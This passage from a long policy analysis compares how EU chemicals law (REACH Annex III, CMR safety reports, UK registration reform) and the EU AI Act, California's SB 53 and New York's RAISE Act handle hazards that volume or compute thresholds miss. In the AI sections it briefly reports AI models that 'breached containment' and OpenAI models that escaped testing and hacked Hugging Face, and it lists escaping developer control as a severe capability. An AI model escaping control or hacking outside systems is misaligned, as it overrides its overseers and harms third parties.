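| Total | €11,660 |

Exposure assessment and communication make up four-fifths of the total. The Commission left further PBT studies out of its overall cost. They would add only about €67,000 if 2.7% of the 85 substances registered solely in this band needed a full PBT assessment, at an average of €29,000 each.

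The cost could also fall. REACH lets later registrants use studies free of charge 12 years after they were submitted, so the data from the 2010 dossiers should have become free after 2022. The early deadline for CMR substances made their data free sooner.

The cost would be modest for most companies. Half of registrants would pay €1,050 or less for all their CMR substances, and 95% would pay less than €12,000. The Commission called this affordable and noted that large companies would pay most of the total. But the median small company would pay €1,293, compared with €933 for the median large one, and would have less revenue to cover it.

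The averages also hide the companies that can't share the cost. About four in five of the substances had no more than five registrants in the tonnage band. The Commission couldn't estimate how high the cost would have to be before a company withdrew its substance, but accepted that some might, especially where only one company would have to pay.

### Checking the break-even figure

The Commission's main economic argument is that one report by the supplier would replace many assessments by users. It calculated that the measure would pay for itself if it saved each user at least €1,261, and compared this with the €1,500 to €3,500 that a user spends assessing one use of one substance.

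The figure of €1,261 per user comes from dividing the total cost by 3,952 users, as the review's table does. The review's text divides by 9,918 instead, which would give €502. The 294 substances have 9,918 downstream users in total, but only 3,952 of them have uses that aren't covered by an existing assessment.

The mistake in the text doesn't weaken the Commission's case, because the smaller number of users gives the more cautious result. Some of the other 5,966 users might also benefit, because their supplier would have to give them information that only a larger competitor's customers now receive.

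A bigger problem is that the Commission counts every euro above €1,261 as a saving. This assumes the report would replace the user's whole assessment, but employers would still have to check their own workplaces. The table shows how much of their present work the report would have to replace to break even.

| User's present cost | Share to replace, 3,952 users | Share to replace, 9,918 users |
|---|---|---|
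| €1,500 | 84% | 33% |
| €2,500 | 50% | 20% |
| €3,500 | 36% | 14% |

The cautious version requires the report to do 84% of each user's work at the lowest cost, which seems optimistic, but it is much more plausible at the two higher costs.

The average also favours substances with many users. In the example with six users, the report costs about €1,940 per user, more than the low estimate of what each spends now. If the substance had no environmental hazard, the cost would fall to €1,260 per user. The measure would therefore probably save money for widely used substances, but might not for a substance that a single importer sells to a few customers.

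The Commission added a second comparison, based on what people are willing to pay to avoid illness and death. Preventing two premature deaths or 13 cases of cancer would justify the €4.98 million. Those are small numbers for 294 substances, 163 of which are carcinogens. But the Commission had no evidence of how many cases the reports would prevent, and presented the comparison only as a supporting argument.

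It also expected benefits that it didn't put a price on. Inspectors would have one set of recommended measures to check against. A registrant would have to assess the use of its substance in articles, which might reveal uses that authorities should restrict. Companies would have to write the detailed study summaries that national authorities now prepare when they propose an official classification.

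The Commission concluded that the extension was "highly recommendable". It limited this conclusion to known and presumed CMR substances and left other low-volume substances to a later review. It also ruled out extending the duty to substances below one tonne, because their makers don't have to submit any data that a report could be based on.

### The British review

After leaving the EU, Britain kept its own version of the law, UK REACH, including the duty to review the gap. *Investigation of the need for CSAs and CSRs* (2023) found 262 CMR substances at 1 to 10 tonnes in the British database, 56 of them only in that band. It estimated that extending the requirement for chemical safety assessments and reports would cost about £3.7 million.

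The British reviewers took their unit costs from the Commission and multiplied them by the number of British substances, so their estimate doesn't independently confirm the EU figure. They also assumed that every company that had notified a substance would register it. Some may drop out, which would lower the cost.

The two reviews differ more on benefits. The British reviewers declined to repeat the comparison with deaths and cancers because they had no data linking the reports to avoided illnesses. They also couldn't separate the reports' effect from that of existing workplace law. They listed possible benefits for workers, the environment and business, but warned that these might be limited if they came only from the 56 substances with no report at higher volumes.

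They proposed no change. The government was already redesigning registration, and the reviewers thought it would be wrong to settle this question separately.

### Ending the Annex III exemption

Requiring a chemical safety report for known CMR substances would not address hazards that nobody has identified. The Commission's later studies therefore also considered requiring more data across the whole 1 to 10 tonne band. One option is to delete Annex III, so that every substance in the band would need full Annex VII data.

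Deleting Annex III alone could have the opposite of the intended effect. Article 12 requires less data for phase-in substances that don't meet the Annex III criteria. Without criteria, no substance could meet them, so a literal reader could conclude that every phase-in substance qualified for the reduced requirements. To prevent this, legislators would have to amend Article 12 as well, or the Commission would have to rewrite the annex so that every substance met its criteria.

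The change would affect few existing registrations, since only 256 substances had reduced data at the end of 2019. If each set of missing tests cost €20,000, the hypothetical figure used earlier, full data for all 256 would cost about €5.1 million, roughly as much as the safety reports. The real cost could be much lower where companies already had some data or could use results from similar chemicals.

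The best argument for the change is that companies would no longer have to prove there are no grounds for suspicion, and ECHA would no longer have to check their reasoning. The change would also remove the advantage a company has when nobody has looked closely at its substance. But apart from the bacterial mutation test, the added tests would do little to find the unknown CMR substances that the early study expected.

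Industry's main objection is cost, particularly for small firms. In a 2024 British consultation on reducing registration data, small businesses said they would need consultants to gather extra information, according to the *Summary of responses and government response* (2026) from Defra, the UK environment department. Respondents put consultants' rates at £100 to £150 an hour, while the government had assumed £32. The Commission's estimates, based on €1,000 a day for a toxicologist, are much closer to the rates that companies reported.

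Another objection is that ending the exemption would require more animal testing. The standard test for acute oral toxicity uses rodents, and it would be required for the substances with the least sign of hazard, where it is least likely to detect toxicity. In the British consultation, supporters of requesting data only when regulators need it often argued that this would avoid additional or duplicated animal tests.

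Environmental groups worry more about hazards that remain hidden. In the same consultation, three-quarters of all respondents agreed that registrations could leave out detailed hazard data without compromising high levels of protection, but 55% of the non-governmental organisations disagreed. Only nine of these organisations took part, and most respondents were businesses, so the totals mainly reflect who replied. The critics argued that regulators can't assess hazards properly without enough data, and that more hazardous substances might enter the British market as a result.

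The arguments for and against testing apply to different substances. A company can reasonably object to testing a chemical that models and experience suggest is harmless. The case for testing is stronger when models can't assess the chemical and few people have used it, because a lack of warning signs is then little evidence of safety. A narrower reform could keep the exemption but require positive evidence of low hazard.

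### The EU revision

The Commission announced a revision of REACH in October 2020, in the strategy accompanied by its review of the safety reports. It then postponed the proposal several times. According to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026), the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, rejected a first version in September 2025.

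On 27 April 2026, Commissioner Jessika Roswall told Members of the European Parliament that the Commission wouldn't issue the proposal. She argued that companies needed legal certainty and that it was the wrong time to reopen the law. SCI's *EU REACH regulation* reports that the German chemical industry association welcomed the decision and called for less bureaucracy. Campaigners had criticised the industry's influence beforehand. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, counted 93 meetings between Commission members and industry and 14 with civil society, according to the Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026).

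The Commission now plans to simplify and update REACH through *comitology*, a procedure for amending the annexes without passing a new law through Parliament and the Council. This matters for the two proposals on low-volume substances:

- Extending the chemical safety report to CMR substances would require an amendment to Article 14, according to the Commission's 2020 review. Comitology can't do that, so the proposal is off the table during the current Commission's term.
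- The Commission could still increase the data requirements for low volumes by amending the annexes, as the National Law Review points out. It might be able to narrow the exemption this way by widening the Annex III criteria.

The Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026), a background paper for a ministers' meeting in June, suggests updating the registration data to reflect hazard classes the EU recently added to its classification law. The new classes may already affect Annex III, even though its text has not changed. The annex's second criterion covers any health or environmental hazard class, so companies seem to have more suspected hazards to rule out.

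The Commission hasn't committed to changing Annex III. In September, it was still unclear which proposed annex amendments would go ahead, according to *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* (Lorusso, 2026).

The Commission has also promised stricter enforcement. For some imports, this could matter more than new rules about what data a registration dossier must contain, because those rules have no effect when a company hasn't registered the substance. Inspectors in 29 European countries recently carried out 2,603 checks and found that one in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration. The project targeted particular products, so the rate may not apply to all imports.

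### The British registration reform

Britain is moving towards requiring less data. About 20,000 substances on its market already had EU registrations, but the British regulator didn't receive the data when the country left the EU, so companies have to register the substances again. Defra estimates that doing this under the existing rules could cost them about £2 billion (range £1.3 billion to £3.3 billion).

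The government's solution is the Alternative Transitional Registration model. Companies would submit conclusions about hazards instead of the full data behind them, and the regulator would have a new power to request data later. Defra's *ATRm hazard data requirements*, an annex to the 2024 consultation, lists the classification and its labelling as the only hazard information that would be required below 10 tonnes.

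For these substances, the Annex III test would no longer affect what companies submit at registration. A company with five tonnes of a suspected carcinogen would submit neither full Annex VII data nor the physicochemical data that the reduced requirements include. For the same amount of a known carcinogen, it would report the classification but still wouldn't need a chemical safety report. Substances new to the British market would stay under the existing rules.

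Wildlife and Countryside Link (2026), a coalition of environmental groups, doubted that the regulator could depart from EU classifications on scientific grounds without the underlying data. It also warned that requesting the data later would bring back the costs and delays the model is meant to avoid. Defra replied that Britain decides its mandatory classifications through a separate process that doesn't rely on registration dossiers. That answers the point about official classifications but doesn't explain what would prompt the regulator to request data on an untested low-volume substance.

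British registration deadlines still depend on both tonnage and hazard profile, as they did in the EU, according to the Scottish Government's *Letter from Cabinet Secretary for Climate Action and Energy*. They were set for October 2026, 2028 and 2030 until *The REACH (Amendment) (No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026), in force since 6 August, moved them to 2029, 2030 and 2031, according to CIRS Group's *UK REACH Transitional Registration Deadline Extension Regulation Officially Published* (2026). This gives the first group about three more years to register and the last group about one.

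The extension didn't introduce the new model, which needs separate legislation. BASA, the trade association for adhesives and sealants, welcomed the extra time but still considers the model unworkable as proposed, according to the Chemical Industry Journal's *BASA welcomes delayed REACH deadlines* (2026).

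## Designating AI models trained below the compute threshold

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) combines a quantity threshold with a rule that can override it, as REACH does with Annex III and Article 23. The quantity is the computation used to train an AI model, counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Above a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, or ten trillion trillion, the law presumes that a model is among the most capable and gives its provider extra duties. Below the threshold, the European Commission can impose the same duties through capability-based designation, a decision about a particular model based on its capabilities or impact.

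### The two routes in Article 51

Both routes lead to the same legal class, the *general-purpose AI model with systemic risk*. The Commission's online copy of the law, in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, gives two conditions, and a model has to meet only one:

- Under Article 51(1)(a), the model has high-impact capabilities, judged with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies". Article 51(2) presumes that it has them above 10²⁵ operations.
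- Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. It can act on its own initiative or after a *qualified alert*, a formal warning from a panel of independent scientists.

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the level needed to qualify should rise as models improve.

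That has an odd consequence for models trained with little compute. Suppose that in 2029 a small company uses fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train a model that can do everything the best model of 2026 could do. If the leading models of 2029 are much better, the small company's model doesn't match them, and the Commission would struggle to designate it for its capabilities, even though a model with the same abilities qualified three years earlier.

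Designation is also limited to general-purpose models. As a rough test, the Commission looks for more than 10²³ training operations and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only plays chess or forecasts the weather does not qualify, however much computation went into it. A model trained only on biological sequences would probably not qualify either.

A common rule of thumb for estimating a language model's training compute is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, it would be just over.

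The count is cumulative and includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data, according to AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*. If the developer of the first model later used another 2 × 10²⁴ operations to improve it, the total would pass 10²⁵ and the presumption would apply.

### What the Commission weighs

Annex XIII lists seven criteria for designation, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*. They fall into three groups.

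| Group | Criteria | When the information is available |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Number of parameters; quality or size of the data set; training compute, or its cost, duration or energy use | Mostly before training |
| Capabilities | Types of input and output; benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy, ability to learn new tasks and access to tools | Types of input and output before training, most test results after it |
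| Reach | Business users in the EU; registered end-users | After release |

The Commission must take all seven criteria into account, but the annex gives them no weights or minimum scores. The only number is in the criteria on reach. The law presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

It isn't clear whether a model's reach alone would be enough to designate it. Article 51(1)(b) allows designation for "capabilities or an impact", and Recital 111 treats reach as a reason separate from capabilities. But the AI Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so the provider of a widely used model without such capabilities could argue that the model can't pose systemic risk.

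### From alert to duties

A provider that expects its model to pass the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. Companies plan their computation in advance, so notification is often due before training starts. The only other ground for notification in the Commission's guidelines is modifying an already high-impact model heavily enough. Otherwise, a provider whose model was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations has no duty to notify the Commission, which has to find the model by other means.

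Suppose a company spends 8 × 10²⁴ operations on a language model, releases it, and then finds that it scores close to the leading models on tests of hacking ability. Designation would go roughly like this:

1. The company doesn't have to notify anyone of the result.
2. The scientific panel sends a qualified alert, or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, notices the scores itself.
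3. The Commission weighs the Annex XIII criteria and designates the model, say on 1 March.
4. The extra duties begin when the Commission informs the company.
5. From 1 September, the company can ask for a reassessment, but it must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation.
6. If the Commission maintains the designation, the company must wait at least another six months before asking again.

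The standard in step 5 depends on the most advanced models, so the company's best argument may be that newer models have overtaken its own, which it could argue without changing its model. An argument based on safeguards would probably fail, because the Commission doesn't accept safeguards as a reason to leave a model out when providers above the threshold contest their classification. The provider must still manage the underlying risk.

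The company could presumably also ask the EU's courts to annul the designation, as it could with other Commission decisions addressed to it.

The Commission must justify designating a model below the threshold before any extra duty applies. For a model above the threshold, the provider must produce evidence that the model is an exception, and its duties continue while the Commission considers that evidence.

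The provider of a designated model must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. If the model is open-source, the provider also loses an exemption from some documentation duties.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026), it can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

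### The record so far

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not seem to have designated any model below the threshold, and no qualified alert about one appears to be public. The Commission could be examining such a model without having announced it.

The Commission appointed the scientific panel only in June 2026. At its second regular meeting on 23 November, the panel was still scoping its first work on evaluations and on risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It had also contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had breached containment.

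The lack of designations is weak evidence that no model warrants one. The panel has had less than six months to raise an alert, and providers below the threshold don't have to report test results that might prompt an alert.

The Commission also hasn't settled how to measure high-impact capabilities. In its guidelines, it calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but considers it the most suitable basis at present for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. Providers can estimate it fairly easily, and it combines model size and training data size in a single number.

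A provider that contests its classification should submit actual or forecast benchmark results, according to the guidelines. They also recommend including details such as the model's architecture, training methods and expected use of tools. They don't give a score that separates high-impact models from the rest.

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adjust the threshold and add benchmarks when necessary to keep up with technology. The consolidated text of July 2026 still had the original 10²⁵ figure and no named benchmarks. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has set up a pool of experts to advise the AI Office on which models belong in the class, and the AI Office has sought outside experts for a workshop on evaluating them, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*.

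### Frontier models below 10²⁶ operations

The question became more pressing on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations.

According to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the initial run. Many of the models used "considerably less" than 10²⁶. Vladimir Nesov, another participant, guessed that several of the company's Opus models were below that level and that its larger Mythos and Fable models were probably above it.

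None of this shows that a frontier model has fallen below the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be under 10²⁶, but the EU presumption would still apply without any designation. The disclosure matters more in the United States, where California's threshold is 10²⁶.

### The compute definitions in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, defines a *frontier model* as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and a *frontier developer* as a company that trains one. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, have the heaviest duties (Maginative, *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*). Companies that reach only the compute threshold have lighter duties, such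 as publishing a shorter transparency report, according to an analysis of the bill for the California Legislature.

The definitions apply to companies first, but most of the duties concern particular models. The California Legislature's official summary of the bill describes a duty to report on catastrophic risks from a company's internal use of "its frontier models". A large developer must also publish a framework covering its frontier models, and a transparency report when it releases a new one. Whistleblower protection, however, covers certain employees of a frontier developer regardless of which of its models they work on.

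The table applies the EU and Californian rules to three general-purpose models from one hypothetical company with $2 billion in revenue.

| Training operations | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁶ | Presumed to have high-impact capabilities | Frontier model, so the model duties apply |
| 6 × 10²⁵ | Presumed to have high-impact capabilities | No model duties, but the company remains a large frontier developer because of the first model |
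| 8 × 10²⁴ | Extra duties if the Commission designates it | Same as the second model |

If the company had trained only the second and third models, SB 53 wouldn't apply to it at all, however capable they were. If Nesov's guesses are right, Anthropic is like the company in the table, in that its largest models make it a frontier developer but SB 53 doesn't require transparency reports for its smaller Opus models.

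California has no power like the one in Article 51(1)(b). An earlier version of the bill would have let the state's Attorney General adjust a key definition by regulation. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the legislature removed that power to address opponents' concerns and also excluded models below the compute threshold. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology is to advise on redefining the law's scope, but the legislature would have to make any change.

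New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also began with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The version the legislature passed in 2025 added a minimum training cost of $100 million. It also covered models made by *distillation*, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, if the original was a frontier model and the new one cost more than $5 million. The distillation rule would have covered some capable models below the compute threshold.

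Later amendments brought New York's RAISE Act close to SB 53, including its revenue threshold. The act should therefore leave the same gap, covering a large developer because of one frontier model but exempting its models below 10²⁶ operations from most duties. Illinois has passed a similar law, and all three states focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

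California may extend its AI safety law to more companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists which companies to cover among the choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. In November, the state went further and recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If the legislature adopted these recommendations, the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations would matter much less.

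### Why compute alone may not be enough

As training methods improve, developers can get more capability from the same amount of compute, so a fixed compute threshold misses increasingly capable models. Recital 111 of the AI Act calls compute "one of the relevant approximations" for capability and presents individual designation as a complement to the threshold.

The table shows how soon a capability that now takes 10²⁶ operations would fall to the EU threshold at three assumed rates of improvement.

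| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|
| By a factor of 2 | 3.3 years |
| By a factor of 3 | 2.1 years |
| By a factor of 6 | 1.3 years |

In the LessWrong discussion, backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because developers might soon be able to train dangerous models on clusters too small to monitor. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. He estimated that if Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and new methods are three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10²⁶ operations to match it. On those guesses, the EU threshold would still cover a model that matched Fable 5.0 for now, but a developer could already train one with the amount of compute at which the Californian definition begins.

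Lawmakers could lower the threshold, but that would also cover more weak models. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, made a similar objection to a proposed US threshold of 10²⁵ operations. He warned that it could raise costs for smaller developers and said it was about one-hundredth of the level of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakens that comparison, since some models that advanced the frontier used less than ten times the proposed amount. The concern about cost still stands, because a small developer could use 10²⁵ operations to train a mediocre model. Capability triggers could exempt that model and still cover a strong one trained with less compute.

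Compute figures are also hard for outsiders to check. Nesov had estimated that Anthropic used about 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train its Opus 4 models, but after the disclosure thought that several were below 10²⁶. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which three civil society groups argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare, and that the EU should be able to verify both compute use and evaluation results. A capability trigger would need such checks as much as a compute threshold does.

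### How well anyone can measure capability

Capability triggers require a reliable way to compare models, and that is getting harder, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from the evaluation group METR by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Lewis (2026) makes the more basic objection, in *General capability*, that no scale of AI capability has equal steps like the degrees on a thermometer. Benchmark scores are related to capability but can distort the differences between models.

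This objection is less damaging to Article 51 than it appears. To decide whether a model matches the most advanced ones, the Commission has to rank models, but it doesn't need to know how much better one is than another. Ranking is still difficult when tests disagree. A model might equal the leaders at writing code but be far behind them in biology, and Annex XIII doesn't specify which should count for more.

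Even a single test leaves room for dispute. If the leading model scores 80% and another scores 76%, the Commission would have to decide whether the second is close enough. The provider could reasonably blame a difference of that size on the choice of questions or the tools the testers allowed. A dispute over whether a model used 9 × 10²⁴ or 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations at least concerns a quantity with an agreed unit.

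### Certainty before training

A developer can estimate compute before it starts training, so it can budget for the extra duties or keep its model below the threshold. A designation is much harder to predict because it depends on test results, the number of users, and how good competitors' models are at the time. This uncertainty is likely to be hardest on small companies that expected to stay outside the rules.

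Most test results for an AI model arrive after training, and according to Recital 111 of the AI Act, people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market. By the time the Commission designates a model, thousands of businesses may already be using it. If the developer has released the model for download, the Commission can't easily get the copies back.

Harm can also occur before release. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company then asked California to strengthen SB 53. EU designation may not help at that stage, because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market.

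Forecasts could give some earlier warning. When a provider contests its classification, the Commission already accepts benchmark forecasts based on scaling analyses, which project a large model's results from those of smaller ones. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers set common limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

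Kaplan agrees that loss helps forecast a model's strength after that first stage, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Two models with the same loss could therefore end up with very different abilities, so regulators would still have to test the finished models.

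## Where the comparison between chemicals and AI models holds and fails

Annex III of REACH and Article 51(1)(b) of the AI Act both deal with hazards that a quantity threshold would miss. The main difference is that under Annex III a company must justify lighter duties, while under Article 51(1)(b) the Commission must act before heavier duties apply.

Few authors seem to have compared chemicals law with AI regulation. A blog post, *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation* (2020), suggests borrowing from chemicals law for well-defined applications such as facial recognition and self-driving vehicles. Companies would register their systems, test them under agreed protocols, share data and document that the systems are safe. The proposal is closer to ordinary REACH registration than to a hazard-based trigger, and it suits products with one known use better than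 general-purpose models.

Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, observes that the EU and the United States have both turned to risk regulation for AI, and examines the shortcomings of that approach. *No data, no market… really?* argues that authorities applying REACH depend on companies for information and resources, so the two sides manage chemical risks together through compromises that weaken the "no data, no market" principle. AI regulators depend on companies in much the same way.

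None of these works seems to compare REACH's Annex III with designation under the AI Act, so the comparison below is an inference from the two laws and from how ECHA and the Commission interpret them.

### The triggers side by side

| | REACH, Annex III | REACH, Article 23 (CMR rule) | AI Act, Article 51(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets off the trigger | A likely CMR, PBT or vPvB property, or wide use plus any likely health or environmental hazard | Classification as a known or presumed CMR substance | Capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models |
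| Standard of proof | "Likely" in the law, any indication in ECHA's guidance | Evidence that meets the classification criteria | A reasoned decision based on seven criteria, without minimum scores |
| Who decides | The company, though ECHA can check later | The company, or the EU through its official list | The Commission |
| What applies if nobody acts | Full data, unless the company justifies less | The later deadline for the company's tonnage | No extra duties |
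| What duty follows | The lowest tier of safety data | Earlier registration with the same data | The top tier of duties for AI models |

Designation is closer to Article 23 than to Annex III in its standard of proof. Designation and Article 23 both require existing evidence of the hazard, so both can miss a substance or model that nobody has examined closely.

The AI Act allows action on suspicion, but only to start an investigation. Under *Article 90*, the scientific panel can send a qualified alert when it has "reason to suspect" that a model belongs in the top class or poses a concrete risk at EU level. The panel must describe the facts and give its reasons. The European Commission can then use its powers to assess the model, but the provider has no extra duties in the meantime. Under REACH's Annex III, a similar level of suspicion is enough to require the company to supply full data.

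### Who has to make the case

Above the compute threshold, the AI Act works more like REACH's Annex III, because it is up to the provider to contest the model's classification. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the provider has to do so with arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption.

Making the case for designating models below the threshold is a lot of work for a small staff. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before its enforcement powers were due to begin (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The scientific panel adds 60 experts, but most of them work in academia, according to the European Commission.

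Regulators often can't learn a closed AI model's training compute from public information. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) found no training compute estimate for 19 of 27 closed AI systems, including all of those from 2026. The Commission can demand information from a provider, but it first needs a reason to look at that provider's model.

Making companies justify lighter duties would reduce this problem, but their justifications would still need checking. Under Annex III, a company that files a plausible argument can keep its reduced dossier unless ECHA challenges it. Only 256 substances had such dossiers at the end of 2019.

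It would also create work for companies whose models pose little risk. ECHA tried to limit this burden for small chemical firms with a template that took them through the Annex III criteria step by step and gave them space to explain each answer. The AI Office could offer a similar template, but it would first need criteria clear enough to put in a checklist.

### What a false alarm costs

Annex III can rely on weak evidence partly because a company flagged by mistake only has to provide some basic tests or expert arguments, and the extra duty ends once the company submits the data.

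If the Commission wrongly designates a model, the provider takes on the continuing duties of the top tier and must wait six months before asking for a reassessment. An "any indication" standard would be hard to defend for duties this heavy, especially when the provider is a small company.

A closer equivalent of Annex III would add only a duty to test the model and submit the results, which the Commission could then use to decide whether to designate the model. The AI Act has no such middle tier. Providers of general-purpose models below the top class mainly have duties on documentation and copyright.

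### One model under both approaches

Suppose a company trains a language model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, 80% of the EU threshold, and sells access to it in Europe. Under the present AI Act, the company has only the ordinary duties of a provider of general-purpose models unless the Commission designates the model.

If a model matches the most advanced ones, it belongs in the AI Act's top class under Article 51(1)(a), even if the European Commission hasn't designated it. Article 52 also requires the provider to notify the Commission. But the Commission's guidelines, which aren't binding, tie notification to training compute. The provider could therefore have legal duties even though no one has established that they apply.

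A hypothetical rule shaped like Annex III would require the company to test the model fully and submit the results in either of two cases:

- **Severe capability:** the model is likely to give serious help with biological or chemical weapons, carry out major cyberattacks, or escape its developer's control.
- **Wide use and a lesser hazard:** many businesses or consumers use the model, and it is likely to cause some less severe harm, for example by writing convincing scam messages or giving unsafe medical advice.

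Otherwise, the company could keep its lighter duties, but it would have to search for warning signs and explain why none applied.

| Evidence about the model | Present AI Act | Rule shaped like Annex III |
|---|---|---|
| Partial test results suggest that it is close to the leading models at hacking | Could support an alert, but duties require a decision | Full testing, because a severe capability is suspected |
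| A closely related model helped novices with steps towards a biological weapon | Could support an alert, but duties require a decision | Full testing, by analogy with read-across in chemistry |
| Customers report scam messages, and 20,000 EU businesses use the model | The number of users counts towards designation, but the reports probably add little | Full testing, because of wide use and a lesser hazard |
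| The same reports, but only three businesses use the model | Designation is very unlikely | Lighter duties, because use is limited |
| The company searches and finds no warning signs | No extra duties | Lighter duties, with a written justification |

In the first two cases, the evidence would be enough to require testing under the hypothetical rule, but under the present law it could only prompt the Commission to investigate. The hypothetical rule would also compare the model with a list of hazards instead of with its competitors. If the model could help someone make a weapon, the release of a better model elsewhere wouldn't change the result.

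The third case shows that the hypothetical rule would require full testing of nearly every widely used model, because almost any general-purpose model can write a scam message. The hazard condition is more selective for chemicals, since almost a third of the substances in the 2018 Danish screening had no predicted hazard. An AI version would need a minimum severity for lesser hazards, or it would amount to a second threshold based on the number of users.

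Neither approach deals well with a danger that nobody has tested the model for, because a search may find nothing even though the danger exists.

### Molecules stay the same, but models change

A substance's intrinsic hazards don't change. Five tonnes made today have the same hazards as five tonnes made in 2010, even if scientists have since discovered that the substance causes cancer or a company has found a new use for it. A sound Annex III assessment can therefore remain valid for years, unless new evidence or a new use affects it.

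An AI model can become more capable after its first assessment. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, so an assessment based only on pretraining would have missed it.

How well an AI model performs also depends on its tools and instructions. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) made separate forecasts of how well AI agents would do on software, hacking and research tasks with low and high *elicitation*, which is the effort people put into improving a model's prompts, tools and surrounding software. A company could truthfully report that its model was poor at hacking, and a customer could later improve the results by connecting it to better tools.

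The Commission's guidelines partly deal with this. They treat everything a provider does to a model after its main training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the provider must keep assessing a designated model as it changes. A provider that has persuaded the Commission to exempt a model above the threshold must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially.

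Changes by other companies are harder to cover. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes a rough test under which a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the example, that would be about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Giving the model access to a web browser or hacking software requires no training, so it would not meet this test.

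A rule structured like Annex III would therefore need an expiry date for each justification, or a list of changes that require a new justification. The early REACH deadline is a partial precedent because, under ECHA's interpretation, a company that obtained new evidence of a CMR property after 2010 had to register immediately.

### Predicting capabilities before testing

Chemists can run a (Q)SAR model on a substance before anyone tests it. The nearest equivalent for AI is forecasting a model's test scores from its training compute, its loss or the results of smaller models.

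These forecasts can work well within one family of models. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes how OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average result on a coding test from models that used up to a thousand times less compute. The average followed a smooth trend, but results on individual problems sometimes got worse as models grew.

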